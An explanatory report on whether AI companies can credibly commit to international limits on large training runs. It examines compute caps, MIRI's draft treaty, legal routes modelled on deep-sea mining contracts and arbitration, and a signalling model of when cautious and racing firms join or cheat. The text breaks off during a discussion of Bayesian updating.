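# Can AI firms credibly commit to international agreements on large training runs?

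## What an AI firm would be promising, and why the promise is in doubt

A training-run agreement is an international agreement to cap, license, delay or monitor the largest computations used to build AI. Governments would negotiate it, but a small number of companies carry out the computations, so it would work only if those companies held back runs that they had the money, chips and commercial reasons to do. Most theory of treaty compliance is about states. Companies differ from states in what they stand to lose, who can punish them and how long the people who made the promise stay in charge, so applying the theory to AI developers takes some care.

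### Large training runs and who carries them out

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, often hundreds of billions or more. Before training, they are close to random. The training program feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the model can write, program or work through a proof. Every shift requires arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

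A large training run is one big enough to produce a frontier model, which is a model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Runs on that scale need thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations can pay for them. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Those in China include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

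Although the number of training operations is only a proxy for danger, regulators favor it because a firm can calculate it before the model exists, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

### What an agreement could ask

The bluntest term is a compute cap, which forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP. A firm can tell beforehand whether a planned run would break the cap, and so can an inspector who knows how many chips will run for how long. A licence allows large runs but requires an authority to approve each one, so the parties would argue about the conditions of approval rather than the size of the run. A waiting period requires a firm to let a fixed time, such as six months, pass between giving notice of a run and starting it. This delay matters because frontier developers compete largely on time.

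An agreement could also tie restraint to what models can do. A firm would keep training until tests showed that its model had reached a defined capability, such as doing AI research without human help, and would then stop until it had specified safeguards in place. This tracks the danger better than an operation count does, but it makes a breach a matter of judgement. Somebody has to choose the tests and decide what counts as reaching the threshold, and the firm will usually know more about its model than anyone who might contradict it. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union proposed a version of this idea. According to The Tribune's comment piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, they asked the United Nations to consider a body that would check compliance and convene states once systems passed a capability threshold. Neither the United States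 nor China signed.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers hold that superintelligence, AI better than people at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a full treaty text with commentary. The draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a cap with a licence:

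| Size of the training run | What a developer may do |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing: the draft prohibits the run |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Train with approval, under monitoring, using only techniques on an official whitelist |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Train freely |

The upper threshold is low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, used about twenty times as much training compute. A firm that kept to the draft could never again train a new model on that scale, though it could keep running the models it already had. Renaming a run would not exempt it, because the draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters by a learning method.

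Only states would be parties to the draft agreement. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, other countries would join over time, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Each party would commit not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Companies would still have to do much more than comply with the cap.

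A company would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the hardware. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, even at their full rated speed, which no real run sustains. That is long enough to make cheating on unmonitored hardware unattractive. But the same chips would pass the lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence, in just over a week, so the cluster rule would do much less to prevent unlicensed runs than prohibited ones.

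Under the draft agreement, firms would also have to give up research on more efficient training methods, and their researchers could expect interviews with inspectors. Without this restriction, a cap on FLOP would limit capabilities less each year as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years after signing, a run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold on the day of signing. If a firm trained above the limits without authorisation, the parties would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

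All this could last for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they also propose reaching it in stages. Their draft is a useful test case because it is among the more demanding proposals, and a promise that requires a firm to give up more needs stronger backing to be believed.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

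No binding international limit on training runs appears to be in force. The closest thing is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to test and report on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but lets developers that comply train models of any size. The proposals that governments are discussing are even less strict.

The most prominent is the "Manchester Compact". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that he would seek it during the United Kingdom's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four "guardrails":

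- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions the size or timing of a training run. More detail may come from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami this December. Burnham wants agreement at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27–28 November 2027. But he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

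He will also be asking governments to move some way from a position they took this year. Weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, every G20 member endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", a set of non-binding guidelines. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* says they advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. A compact could include independent checks without creating a new body, but someone would still have to carry them out.

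*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their September summit. Both describe an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to have a communication channel for AI incidents. The Tribune points out that the two sides have not defined an incident, so neither knows when to use the channel. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the speech.

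Later that month Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Trump then announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail about what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Nothing either government has made public from these exchanges limits a training run or imposes a duty on a company.

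A firm that wanted to bind itself this month would therefore have no treaty regime to join. It could sign voluntary texts, such as the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's signatories set themselves control milestones on 3 December.

### Credible commitment and time inconsistency

If a real agreement were reached and a firm joined it sincerely, a sceptic could still doubt that the firm would comply. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the firm making it will still find it best to keep it when the time comes. A firm that is sincere when it signs may later find it better to break the promise.

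The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by restricting its own future choices, provided that others can see the restriction. The book made this idea central to the study of bargaining. One of his examples is a corporation's legal right to be sued. No one would lend to a firm that courts could not compel to repay, so being open to lawsuits lets a firm make promises that others can rely on.

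Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), analysed what goes wrong when such exposure is missing. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once the houses stand, the government will prefer paying for defences to letting residents drown, so they build. This problem is called time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce today is one the government will later want to abandon, and everybody can foresee this from the start.

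An AI firm could face the same problem as the government. Suppose that in January it promises to carry out no training run above an agreed size for the rest of the year, and its managers mean it. In response, ministers drop a harsher bill, a rival makes a similar pledge, and researchers who had thought of resigning over safety decide to stay. By June the firm is three months behind another developer and losing large customers, and it has the chips and the design for a run that would close the gap. It has already received much of the benefit of its promise, and keeping the promise now means staying behind and losing more customers. The managers therefore have more reason to break it than they had in January, even though their values haven't changed.

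If the leading developer is outside the agreement, the firm can argue with some justification that its own restraint no longer protects anybody. If the leader is a member that gained its lead lawfully, for example through better data, the firm lacks that excuse but is still tempted to break its promise. In both cases, ministers and rivals who can foresee in January that the firm will be tempted in June will discount the promise. A firm that wants to be believed therefore has its own reason to want a penalty for breach.

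Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the lead of American companies over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow down; if they slow by more, the Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Announcing a condition on restraint in advance is not dishonest, and a conditional promise may even be more believable than an absolute one if outsiders can check the condition. They would struggle to check this one, because it is unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If nobody fixes the required lead beforehand, the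 firm will decide for itself later whether the condition has been met.

### Two questions about joining

Joining an agreement can reveal what a firm already intended, and it can change what the firm will do, but often it does only one of these. A company that builds products on other people's models, and never planned a run above 10^24 FLOP, could accept MIRI's cap and comply fully. Joining would accurately reflect the company's plans without changing them. If a government instead forced every developer in the country to join, membership would reveal nothing about any developer's intentions, but the penalties might restrain them all.

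It is hard to say what a firm that signed the Dumfries House Principles would have to do to breach them. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles, which emerged from a meeting of AI leaders convened by King Charles and appeared on 4 December, expressly do not prescribe a regulatory system.

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular firm needs an answer to the first question, and someone drafting terms needs an answer to the second. The drafter would be wrong to treat members' good behavior as proof that the terms work. Both answers depend on five quantities.

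| Symbol | Meaning | In the example of the firm that falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the firm gains by being a member | The dropped bill, the rival's pledge, the researchers who stay |
| K | The cost of joining and of undergoing inspection | Staff time, and the risk that inspectors learn trade secrets |
| C | The cost of compliance: what the firm gives up by holding back a run it would otherwise carry out, which is also what it gains by breaching | The customers and revenue that the forbidden run would win back |
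| q | The probability that others detect a breach and act on it | The chance that an inspector or an employee exposes the run and a government responds |
| L | The total loss that follows if they do | Fines, lost contracts, lost access to chips, a damaged name |

The net benefit of joining is B − K, and the expected penalty is qL. A firm can estimate B and K fairly well on the day it signs. C is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast rivals move afterward, and the firm has a strong reason to keep its estimate of C private.

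## Identify who is legally bound when a firm joins

How much a firm would lose by breaching a training-run agreement depends first on who could bring a claim against it. A treaty binds the states that join it. When a minister announces that a company "has joined", the company may have signed a contract, made a speech or come under a new domestic law, and who can bring a claim differs in each case.

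### Why a company cannot ordinarily be party to a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A later convention, the *1986 VCLTIO*, covers treaties that international organisations make with states or with each other, but neither convention covers agreements with companies.

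A company's agreement with a government can still be binding, but as a contract. The International Court of Justice considered such an agreement in 1952, after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The company had signed a concession with Iran in 1933, after Britain took an earlier dispute to the League of Nations, and Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two countries. The court ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, that Britain was not a party to it, and that the court had no jurisdiction. A frontier developer that signed a document with twenty governments would likewise have a contract, and the governing law and the court for disputes would depend largely on its terms.

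A firm can take part in a training-run agreement in four main ways. Its home state can join a treaty and pass laws to implement it, or the firm itself can sign a contract with an international body, make a public pledge, or enter a private contract that arbitrators can enforce.

### A state treaty carried into domestic law

The draft by Scher and colleagues takes the first form, in which states make promises to each other. A state that discovers a run above the limit must halt it and report it to the coalition's technical body. The state then needs domestic law to make its promise binding on firms.

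Under such a law, the firm owes its duty to its home state, whose regulators and prosecutors can act against it. Other governments usually can't. If an American developer broke the cap, China's complaint would be against the United States, under whatever dispute procedure the treaty contained. China would have to rely on the US government to punish the firm, even though that government might welcome the firm's lead. Ratifying the treaty might not be enough to bind the developer. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice against Texas because Congress had passed no law to give it effect.

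*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a way to give other states more leverage. Governments would require developers to notify them of frontier runs and, eventually, to obtain approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor these national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Governments could also prevent non-compliant domestic firms from accumulating chips. The agency would mostly judge states, so a firm would still have no direct duty to it, but other states could withhold chips without having to win a lawsuit.

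An entity that cannot sign a treaty can still accept inspections under a separate agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under their own draft treaty. A company could likewise sign a three-way agreement with its home state and the inspecting body. Deep-sea mining companies already do something similar.

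### A contract with an international body: deep-sea mining

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's member states, controls who may explore for them. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority.

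Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The public version of NORI's contract, the International Seabed Authority's *ISA Contract for Exploration (Republic of Nauru)* (2011), covers four areas of the Pacific that together are nearly the size of Scotland. Its stated term ran from 22 July 2011 to 22 July 2026.

The standard terms for such contracts are in International Seabed Authority's *Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration for Polymetallic Nodules in the Area*. The contractor gets the exclusive right to explore for nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock) in its area, and the Authority can suspend, end or revise the contract only under the clauses that provide for it. In return, the contractor agrees:

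- to treat the terms of the contract as enforceable;
- to obey the applicable rules of the convention and the Authority, and the decisions of the Authority's organs;
- to let inspectors board its vessels and examine its equipment, logs and records;
- to comply with emergency orders, which may require it to suspend work at once.

If the contractor ignores an emergency order, the Authority's Council can take the necessary measures itself and charge the contractor for them, in addition to any monetary penalty. The firm owes these duties directly to the Authority. The firm and the Authority can bring claims against each other before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Either can take a dispute about the meaning of the contract to commercial arbitration instead.

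The sponsor's position was less clear. As the American Society of International Law (2011) recounts, Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company and then asked the Authority to defer the applications. Nauru feared that sponsorship could leave it with liabilities beyond its means, so in March 2010 it asked the Authority to seek an advisory opinion from the chamber.

ITLOS's unanimous opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that the convention binds only states, and that sponsorship exists to make its rules effective for companies that are subject to domestic law. A sponsor must "ensure" that its contractor complies, but this is a duty of conduct, which lawyers call due diligence. The sponsor must make its best possible efforts but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

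Due diligence still requires the sponsor to keep laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the contract lasts, and to make the contractor's obligations enforceable. The sponsor may also need to supervise the contractor actively. The standard rises with the risk, and measures that were once sufficient can become inadequate as knowledge advances. The sponsor cannot meet its duty just by signing its own contract with the contractor, because outsiders could not invoke that contract and might never see it. Sponsors also have some direct duties, such as assisting the Authority, and taking reasonable care over the contractor does not excuse a failure to perform them.

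Three actors therefore have overlapping duties. The International Seabed Authority's *Matrix of Rights and Obligations* (2022) separates the contractor's obligations, the Authority's rights and obligations, and those of the sponsoring state. Negotiators of a training-run agreement could draw up the same three columns before writing any clauses, to check that none is empty.

### What could carry over to training runs

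The promise to obey the Authority's rules, including later ones, would be especially useful. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025) favor putting mining contractors' mandatory duties in regulations, because the Authority can amend those unilaterally but needs the contractor's consent to amend a contract. The same reasoning applies to a compute cap. The FLOP limit will probably have to fall as algorithms improve, and a firm whose contract contained the number could veto any reduction. The contract should instead refer to a limit that the international body sets. Firms could fairly ask for a notice period and a procedure for changes, since otherwise nobody could estimate the compliance cost they were accepting.

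The convention's enforcement rule could carry over too. A decision of the chamber is enforceable in every member state in the same way as a judgment of that state's highest court. An equivalent clause in an AI agreement would let an international body pursue a developer's assets in any member state where that developer did business. But the clause would not reach assets in a country that stayed out, and the United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention.

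The bargain behind the mining contract is harder to reproduce with AI. A mining company signs because it wants a secure, exclusive claim to a piece of seabed, but an AI developer with a data centre already has what it needs to train. The international body would therefore have to control something developers want. The obvious candidate is access to new chips, as Belfield proposes.

Copying the seabed clause that lets a mining contractor renounce its rights at any time without penalty would seriously undermine a training-run agreement. The clause is harmless in seabed mining because a contractor that renounces its rights also loses its permission to explore, and it remains liable for obligations it has already incurred. A developer that renounced a training-run contract would regain its freedom to train, which it would want if it had fallen behind.

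Unlike the Area, a data centre lies within a state's territory, so an international inspector cannot lawfully enter it without that state's consent. Both the developer and the state hosting the computers would therefore have to agree, even if the firm's headquarters were elsewhere.

The seabed rules deal with part of this problem. A contractor's state of nationality must sponsor it. If another state or its nationals effectively control the contractor, that state must sponsor it too. The ITLOS judges warned against sponsors "of convenience", which companies might choose for their lax regulation. The safeguard depends on how strictly the Authority interprets control. NORI's contract lists only Nauru as sponsor, although NORI has long had a Canadian parent, The Metals Company. The parent has since sought a US permit outside the Authority's system.

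No state has to sponsor a firm, so the home state has a say over what its firms sign. But a developer that wants to bind itself cannot do so if its government refuses to sponsor it.

### A public pledge at an international meeting

A company needs no sponsor to make a pledge, which helps explain why AI companies could make one so easily at the Seoul summit in 2024. But a pledge creates few legal obligations. States can bind themselves through public statements alone. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when its president and ministers announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. That rule applies to states, so a chief executive's statement does not give other governments a claim under international law, even if it is made at the same event as a president's.

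Domestic law may indirectly bind a firm to its promise. In many countries a regulator can act against a firm that deceives consumers, and shareholders can sue over statements that misled them. But these laws protect customers and investors, some of whom might welcome a training run that the agreement forbids. It is also hard to show that a promise was false when the firm made it, because the managers may have meant it at the time.

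A statement about the past is easier to test than a promise about the future, because a claim such as "We trained no model above the limit last year" is already true or false when the firm publishes it. A pledge would therefore carry more legal risk if each signatory also agreed to publish such a statement every year, signed by a named officer.

### A private contract with arbitration

Two developers could promise each other to stay below a cap, or one could make the promise to a chip supplier, an insurer or a charity. In the Bangladesh Accord, clothing brands made enforceable promises to trade unions about factory safety. If a party breaks such a contract, another party can take the dispute to arbitration, where privately appointed arbitrators make a binding decision.

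More than 170 states, including the United States and China, have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. A developer could therefore face enforcement in most places where it has assets, without a new AI treaty. The United States and China enforce awards under the convention only in commercial disputes, so it would help if the developer's promise were part of a commercial deal, such as a contract to supply chips.

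The main weakness of a contract is that only the parties, and anyone to whom it gives rights, can sue to enforce it. If two rivals both regret their promise, they can release each other, and the public cannot stop them. At least one party with the power to sue should therefore have no stake in the race. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may be forming an illegal cartel. Developers would probably need an exemption or a government mandate before signing.

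### When the home state answers for a firm's breach

If a developer secretly trains a model above the agreed limit, other governments may want to hold its home state responsible, but international law doesn't normally treat a private company's acts as acts of the state. The ITLOS judges noted exceptions, citing the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, for a company that the state has empowered to act as its organ and for conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own. The articles also cover conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state's ownership of shares in a company does not by itself meet that test.

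An ordinary commercial run would thus remain the firm's own act, while a run ordered by a defence ministry would count as the state's. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier runs through a public-private partnership. If governments directed those runs, they would struggle to blame the companies for a breach.

If the firm alone committed the breach, other states can hold its home state liable only by showing that the home state failed in its own duty of care. Suppose the home state has passed a licensing law, funded an inspectorate and checked every declared data centre each quarter, but the firm rents chips abroad through a shell company and trains there for five months. If a tribunal finds that the home state took reasonable care, the state is not liable. The firm is liable, but only to whoever holds a claim against it. If the firm joined solely through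 domestic law, only its home state holds that claim, so the other governments lose what they bargained for and have no one to sue.

The ITLOS judges recognised a similar gap in mining. A sponsor does not have to cover damage that its contractor cannot pay for if the sponsor took every appropriate measure, or if the sponsor's carelessness did not cause the damage. The judges suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

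A trust fund would do little about a forbidden training run, because compensation can pay to clean up pollution but cannot undo a developer's lead or recall a model that others have copied. The seabed convention also makes a sponsor liable only if damage occurs, and a forbidden run might cause no measurable harm for years. The judges noted that customary international law can hold a state responsible without material damage. A training-run agreement should expressly make the run itself a breach, even if it causes no damage, and provide remedies such as halting the run and placing the model's parameters in secure custody. It should also specify who can bring a claim, which the seabed rules fail to do for damage.

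The agreement could go further and hold the home state responsible for every forbidden run, however careful the state had been. Scher and colleagues may have drafted something close to this, since their text requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. But they say they are not well versed in international law, so they may not have meant "prevent" as a strict legal standard. Strict responsibility would push governments to search harder, especially when the offender is a national champion. But it could tempt a government that discovered a breach to conceal it, and some states would refuse to join on such terms. A better rule would presume that the home state had been careless unless it could prove otherwise, since it holds most of the evidence about its own inspections.

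### What the firm should sign

| Route | Who owes the duty | To whom | Who can bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State treaty carried into domestic law | The home state under the treaty; the firm under domestic law | The state owes it to the other parties; the firm owes it to the home state | Other states against the home state; the home state against the firm |
| Firm's contract with an international body | The firm under the contract; the sponsoring state under the treaty | The firm owes it to the body; the sponsor owes it to the treaty's other parties | The body and the firm against each other; other states, and probably the body, against a careless sponsor |
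| Public pledge at an international meeting | The firm, morally | The public at large | Nobody on the pledge alone; regulators or investors if the firm misled people |
| Private contract with arbitration | The firm | The other parties to the contract | Those parties, and anyone else to whom the contract gives rights |

A state can join an existing treaty by depositing a document called an instrument of accession. A firm's equivalent would be a contract with the international body, which its home state should countersign and back with legislation. It should contain at least these terms:

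- The covered entities include the parent company at the top of the group, so that the firm cannot sign through a subsidiary with no chips or money.
- The parent answers for all affiliates that it controls, including any that it creates or buys later.
- Rented compute counts towards the limit, as does any training that another company carries out on the firm's behalf.
- The firm consents to inspection of its records and of every site that it owns or rents, much as states accept inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and attaches the written consent of each host state.
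- The contract names a forum for disputes and the parties that may bring a claim there, and the firm agrees that courts in every member state may enforce the result.
- Notice of withdrawal takes effect only after a fixed period, such as twelve months, during which the cap still applies and inspectors can make a final visit. The firm remains liable for earlier breaches.

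## Judge what joining reveals about a firm's intentions

A developer that signs a contract with all those terms may intend to keep them, or it may expect to break them undetected. Outsiders cannot see its intentions, but they can ask what sort of firm would find it worthwhile to sign.

### Why a signal has to cost some senders more than others

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic reasoning in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers want able workers but cannot tell in advance who is able. Suppose they pay people with degrees $40,000 more. A degree costs an able student $20,000 in fees and effort, but it costs a less able student $50,000 because they need extra years and tutoring. Only the able students will take degrees, and employers will be right to pay more for them, even if the courses teach nothing useful. If a degree cost everybody $20,000, everybody would take one and employers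 would learn nothing. An expensive act is therefore informative only if the people it is meant to exclude would find it more expensive, or less rewarding, than others do.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a national leader can make an intention believable. Leaders can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops.

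A firm ties its hands by doing something that changes which choice will be best for it later. For example, signing a contract with a $3 billion penalty for breaching a compute cap gives an AI firm a new reason to comply. A pure sunk cost can only reveal what the firm already wanted, because the money is gone whether or not it complies. A firm that spends $300 million on a testing laboratory has roughly the same reasons to breach the cap as it had before.

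Many real acts have both effects. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whether or not war follows and also improves the chance of winning. The leaders in Fearon's model never bluff in equilibrium, but bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these two properties allow four combinations, and he named the two that Fearon left out. The sender incurs installment costs in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. It incurs reducible costs at once but recovers some of them if it does what it said it would do. For example, a government that builds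 bomb shelters loses fewer people if it carries out its threat to fight.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Some of the paper's examples are open to companies and others only to governments. The table sorts them and adds a few more.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What a firm can do | What only a state can do |
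|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Make a public commitment, or sign a contract with penalties | Vote in a multilateral body, ratify a treaty, or make a breach a crime |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Build testing facilities | Set up a licensing system for AI |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keep accounts of how its data centres use their chips | Fund a national inspectorate |
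| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some by keeping the promise | Invest in models whose workings people can interpret, or place money in escrow | Place public assets in escrow with other governments |

A firm can send all four kinds of signal, but it can't tie its hands as tightly as a state can. It can't make its own breach a crime, and its government may have to agree before an international body can inspect it.

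Unlike sunk costs, installment costs have the weakness that the sender may stop paying them. A firm that promises to fund outside evaluators for five years can dismiss them after one. Quek notes that such a signal may need tied hands to support it. Here, the firm could sign a contract that requires it to pay for all five years even if it dismisses the evaluators.

Quek also ran experiments on how much each kind of cost persuades people. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a signal with a small cost was no more convincing than one with no cost, and only a large cost raised credibility. For reducible costs, even small ones helped. The experiments measured what people believed, not whether they were right. Still, the results suggest that firms will get little credit for token gestures, and they are a reason to take escrow more seriously than negotiators usually do.

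Sunk costs sometimes reveal nothing about intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive United States would gain more from keeping them calm until it had that lead than a restrained one would, because it plans to exploit the lead afterwards. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. A firm that intends to cheat on a training-run agreement could be in the same position. If its signature persuades rivals to hold back, it gains more by secretly continuing large training runs than an honest member gains by holding back too.

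### When joining separates cautious firms from racing firms

A cautious firm has a low compliance cost, C, perhaps because its managers think a very large run is dangerous and would hesitate to carry it out anyway. A racing firm has a high C because it is counting on the run to overtake a competitor. Outsiders cannot see either firm's C.

Let the value of staying out be zero. A firm that stays out carries out its large run and keeps the proceeds, so the other choices are measured against that. If it joins and complies, it receives the net benefit of joining but gives up the run:

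B − K − C

If it joins and cheats, it receives the same net benefit and keeps the run, but it faces the expected penalty:

B − K − qL

Each firm picks the best of the three. Once inside, it complies if C is smaller than qL and cheats if C is larger. Joining separates the two firms when

cautious firm's C < B − K < both qL and the racing firm's C.

Under the first inequality, the cautious firm gains from joining even though it will comply. Under the other two, the racing firm loses by joining, whether it would comply or cheat.

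These figures are invented and in billions of dollars. C is 0.5 for the cautious firm and 6 for the racing firm, and a firm loses L = 10 if others detect a breach and act on it.

| B − K | q | qL | Cautious firm | Racing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | Joins and complies, gaining 1.5 | Joins and cheats, gaining 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | Joins and complies, gaining 1.5 | Stays out; cheating would lose 1 and complying would lose 4 |
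| 6.5 | 0.3 | 3 | Joins and complies, gaining 6 | Joins and cheats, gaining 3.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.7 | 7 | Joins and complies, gaining 6 | Joins and complies, gaining 0.5 |

With a net benefit of 2 and a 10% chance of detection, both firms sign, but the racing firm intends to cheat. Raising the chance of detection to 30% keeps the racing firm out, so only a firm that will comply signs. If governments then make membership more attractive, for instance by reserving public contracts for members, but don't improve detection, the racing firm signs again and cheats.

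Both firms comply only when membership is valuable and breaches are likely to be caught. Signing then reveals nothing about their intentions, but this doesn't matter because the penalty holds both firms to the terms. A drafter should generally prefer this outcome to one in which the racing firm reveals itself by refusing to join. Identifying that firm is of little use if it goes on to build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

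A firm decides whether to join based on its own estimate of q, so a racing firm that underestimates the inspectors will join and cheat under terms that should have kept it out.

### Setting the price of entry

A drafter who cannot raise the penalty might try raising K, the cost of joining. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models this choice for states, with one state deciding whether to join an institution and a second deciding whether to cooperate with it. She assumes that the institution can punish members enough to restrain a reliable state but not an unreliable one, a situation she considers typical. She notes that members of military alliances break their commitments about 25% of the time in war. The entry cost is then useful only in a middle range, because unreliable states join to exploit the others if it is too low and reliable states also stay away if it is too high.

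The same thing happens with the two AI firms when q is 0.1. Raising K by 1.2 reduces the net benefit of joining from 2 to 0.8. The cautious firm still gains 0.3 by joining and complying, but the racing firm would now lose 0.2 by joining and cheating, so it stays out. If K rises by another 0.4, the cautious firm stays out too. The entry costs that keep out only the racing firm span just half a billion dollars, and whoever sets the entry cost cannot see either firm's C. This range exists only because the expected penalty exceeds the cautious firm's C. If the expected penalty were below that C, both firms would cheat and no entry cost could tell them apart.

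A requirement that burdens a cheat more than an honest firm would be easier to get right. One candidate is to let inspectors examine a firm's training records from the past year before admitting it, which would be hardest on a firm hiding a forbidden run. This would still burden honest firms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observes that evaluators have not received everything that phrase implies, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

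The model also assumes that both firms benefit equally from joining, but a racing firm may value its rivals' restraint more, for the reason Patell and Guest give. If the racing firm's net benefit were 3.5 instead of 2, it would join and cheat even at q = 0.3.

The other assumption is that C stays constant, but it may change if the firm falls behind a competitor. At q = 0.3, the cautious firm would cheat if its C rose from 0.5 to 4. Patell and Guest describe two such difficulties for states. In a power shift, the gains from breaking a promise outgrow penalties that once seemed large. In a type shift, new leaders take over or the existing leaders' goals change. A signature is therefore evidence of a firm's intentions when it signed, and becomes weaker evidence of them over time.

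### How far a signature should change someone's mind

There are more than two types of firm, and nobody outside knows these quantities exactly, so signing usually changes the odds about a firm's intentions without proving what they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

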